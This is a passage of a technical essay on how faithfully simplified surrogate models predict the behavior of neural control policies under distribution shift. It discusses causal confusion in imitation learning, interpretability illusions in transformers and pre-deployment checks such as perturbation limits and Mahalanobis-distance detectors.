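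To measure the effect, de Haan and colleagues trained pairs of policies on the same demonstrations. One policy in each pair also received the expert's previous action, for instance as a small number in the corner of the game screen. In Pong, that policy had a lower error on held-out recordings but earned less reward. The researchers point to the same pattern in another group's driving experiments. A policy given the car's recent path predicted held-out actions better than one without it, but drove only about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions.

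A brake light depends on the policy's own actions, so the correlation breaks as soon as the surrogate takes control, and an ordinary rollout can expose the fault. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this reliance on past actions the most frequent form of causal confusion. An opponent's paddle, by contrast, follows the ball whoever is playing, so ordinary games will never show whether a policy uses the paddle or the ball.

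*CIVIL* (2025) gives a household example of the second kind. A robot trained to pick up a cup that always stands beside a bowl may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl. It would pass every test in that kitchen until someone moved the bowl.

The goal in these papers is for the imitator to learn the right cue for the task. A surrogate should instead use whatever cue the network uses. If the network follows the opponent's paddle, a faithful surrogate must follow it too, and must miss the ball when the opponent disappears.

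Part of de Haan and colleagues' remedy still applies with that change of aim. They train one network to imitate the expert under every choice of inputs, by hiding a random subset each time and telling the network which inputs are hidden. With n inputs, this gives 2ⁿ candidate policies. They run a mixture of the candidates, find the states where the candidates disagree most, and ask the expert what to do there. The answers show which inputs the expert uses. The method needed far fewer expert queries than DAgger.

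A second version, for when no expert is available, selects the candidate that earns the most reward. This would be a mistake for a surrogate, because it would select a candidate that uses the ball over one that uses the paddle, whatever the network does.

Even the first version can miss a correlation that holds throughout the runs. If two sensors agree whichever policy is in control, candidates that use different sensors always output the same actions. We can tell them apart by giving the network a made-up input in which sensor 1 reads 1 and sensor 2 reads 0, and checking whether the action is −1.05 or 0.

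### Simplified models outside their training range

A simplified model can also diverge from the original in new conditions for reasons other than correlated inputs. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) simplified part of a network and left the rest unchanged. They used small transformers, the type of network behind language models. The tasks involved sequences of text, so there was no plant and no feedback.

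In the main task, a network reads a string of nested brackets of 20 types and predicts the closing ones. For example, after "( [ ]" the next closing bracket must be ")". Training used 200,000 strings with brackets nested at most 10 deep. The trained networks were almost perfect on new bracket patterns and about 75 percent accurate on strings nested more deeply than any in training.

The network finds the matching bracket by comparing lists of 32 numbers, one for each position in the string. Friedman and colleagues replaced these lists with simpler versions and checked how often the network's prediction stayed the same. When they kept only the four most important directions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns, but on new patterns it made many errors that the original didn't. Sorting the lists into a few clusters had a similar effect.

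Another simplification replaced the network's weighted average over all positions with the single highest-scoring position. The simplified network matched the original on both familiar and new patterns. On deeper nesting it did slightly better, so using it to predict the original's failures would have underestimated them.

Friedman and colleagues suggest that the four directions captured coarse features, such as whether the nesting depth is odd or even. These are often enough for familiar strings, but new ones require finer detail. The researchers chose the directions using 1,000 training strings, and including deeper strings might have helped. But the simplification would probably still drop a feature that matters for new cases if it accounts for little of the variation in the data. The highest-score version used no data and still diverged from the original, so better data alone can't solve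 the problem.

They found the same pattern in larger networks trained to complete Java code. The simplified networks were less faithful on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, and the difference was largest where the network had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. After they simplified one particular component, predictions of repeated names matched the original 75 percent of the time in Java and as little as 61 percent in the other languages. But they found no loss of fidelity on Java code with deeper nesting. They simplified only one component at a time, and expect that simplifying several together could make things worse.

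How fidelity changes also depends on the direction of the shift. *Faithful to What?* (2025) fits a linear surrogate to a network that predicts house prices in California. The surrogate's fidelity score held up for the tenth of homes in the highest-income areas but fell to 0.289 for the tenth in the lowest-income areas, because the network's predictions there are strongly nonlinear. A test on only one of these groups would have missed this difference.

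Researchers have since tried to predict behavior in new conditions from a network's internals. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of transformers on simple tasks that several rules could solve perfectly. The networks did equally well on familiar data but followed different rules on new data. The researchers could often predict which rule a network would follow from its attention patterns on familiar data alone. Disabling those patterns sometimes strengthened the predicted rule, so a pattern can be a good predictor of behavior without causing it.

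*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) identifies the internal steps that cause a language model to solve a task on familiar inputs, then predicts that the model will answer a new input correctly if it goes through the same steps. The paper tests this approach on five tasks.

A surrogate fitted only to a policy's inputs and outputs can't benefit from either approach. Someone with access to the network's weights might use them to choose between surrogates that fit equally well. Nobody in these studies tried this with a policy that controls a plant, where the predictions would also have to stay accurate under feedback.

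Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list the general problem among the field's unsolved questions in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks. They warn that a mechanism researchers fail to find in a simplified model may still be present in the original. So if a formula that approximates a control policy omits the opponent's paddle, that is no evidence that the network ignores the paddle.

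### What to check before deployment

An engineer with a simulator can change one property of the plant at a time, such as a mass, a delay or the strength of a motor, and find the value at which each policy fails. On the doubling plant, the limits on a are 2.05 for the network, 2.02 for u = −1.02x and 2.12 for u = −1.12x. These limits are more informative than a single test at a = 2.01, which all three policies pass. As with stability margins, runs have to be long enough to catch slow growth, and some should combine several changes.

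The test is meant to show whether the surrogate can be trusted for changes that nobody has simulated. If the network can be run on every changed plant, no surrogate is needed to predict its behavior there. It is therefore best to hold some changes back while building and choosing the surrogate, then compare the surrogate's limit with the network's on those changes. A surrogate whose limit is consistently lower than the network's raises false alarms, while one whose limit is ever higher can hide failures.

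The easiest test of how the two policies respond to broken correlations between inputs uses recorded observations and doesn't require the plant. The evaluator replaces one input with its value from another time, then compares how much the network's action changes with how much the surrogate's does. If the replacement changes only one of the two actions, the policies depend on different information.

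Scrambling can also produce observations that would never occur, such as a pole that is falling fast but stays at the same angle. A disagreement there may not matter, so it makes sense to focus on changes that could happen, like a stuck sensor or a bowl in a new place. *Imitating, Fast and Slow* (2022) runs a test of this kind in closed loop. The policy receives an extra signal during training that correlates with high reward, and the signal is switched off at test time. Every standard imitation method in the comparison failed. The paper's own method, which plans ahead while the policy is running, recovered its normal performance in all three environments.

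**Unfamiliar states.** A detector can warn when the machine enters states unlike those used to fit the surrogate. Checking each input against its recorded minimum and maximum isn't enough. Suppose two sensors each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.99. Readings of 1 and −1 are each common, but the sensors would almost never produce them together. The *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how unusual a point is given the correlations in the data, is about 14 for this pair and about 1 when both sensors read 1.

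A warning means that the surrogate has no data to support its prediction, but the prediction may still be right, as it was for the expensive end of the Californian housing market. The absence of a warning does not guarantee that nothing has changed, because a dynamics shift can leave the states within their usual range. When a rises from 2 to 2.03, the network still brings the state from any familiar start to zero without leaving the old range, but it takes about two and a half times as many steps. We can detect that change by comparing each new state with the old plant model's prediction. The difference is 0.03x, which is easy to see after a large push but too small to distinguish from sensor noise when the machine is nearly at rest.
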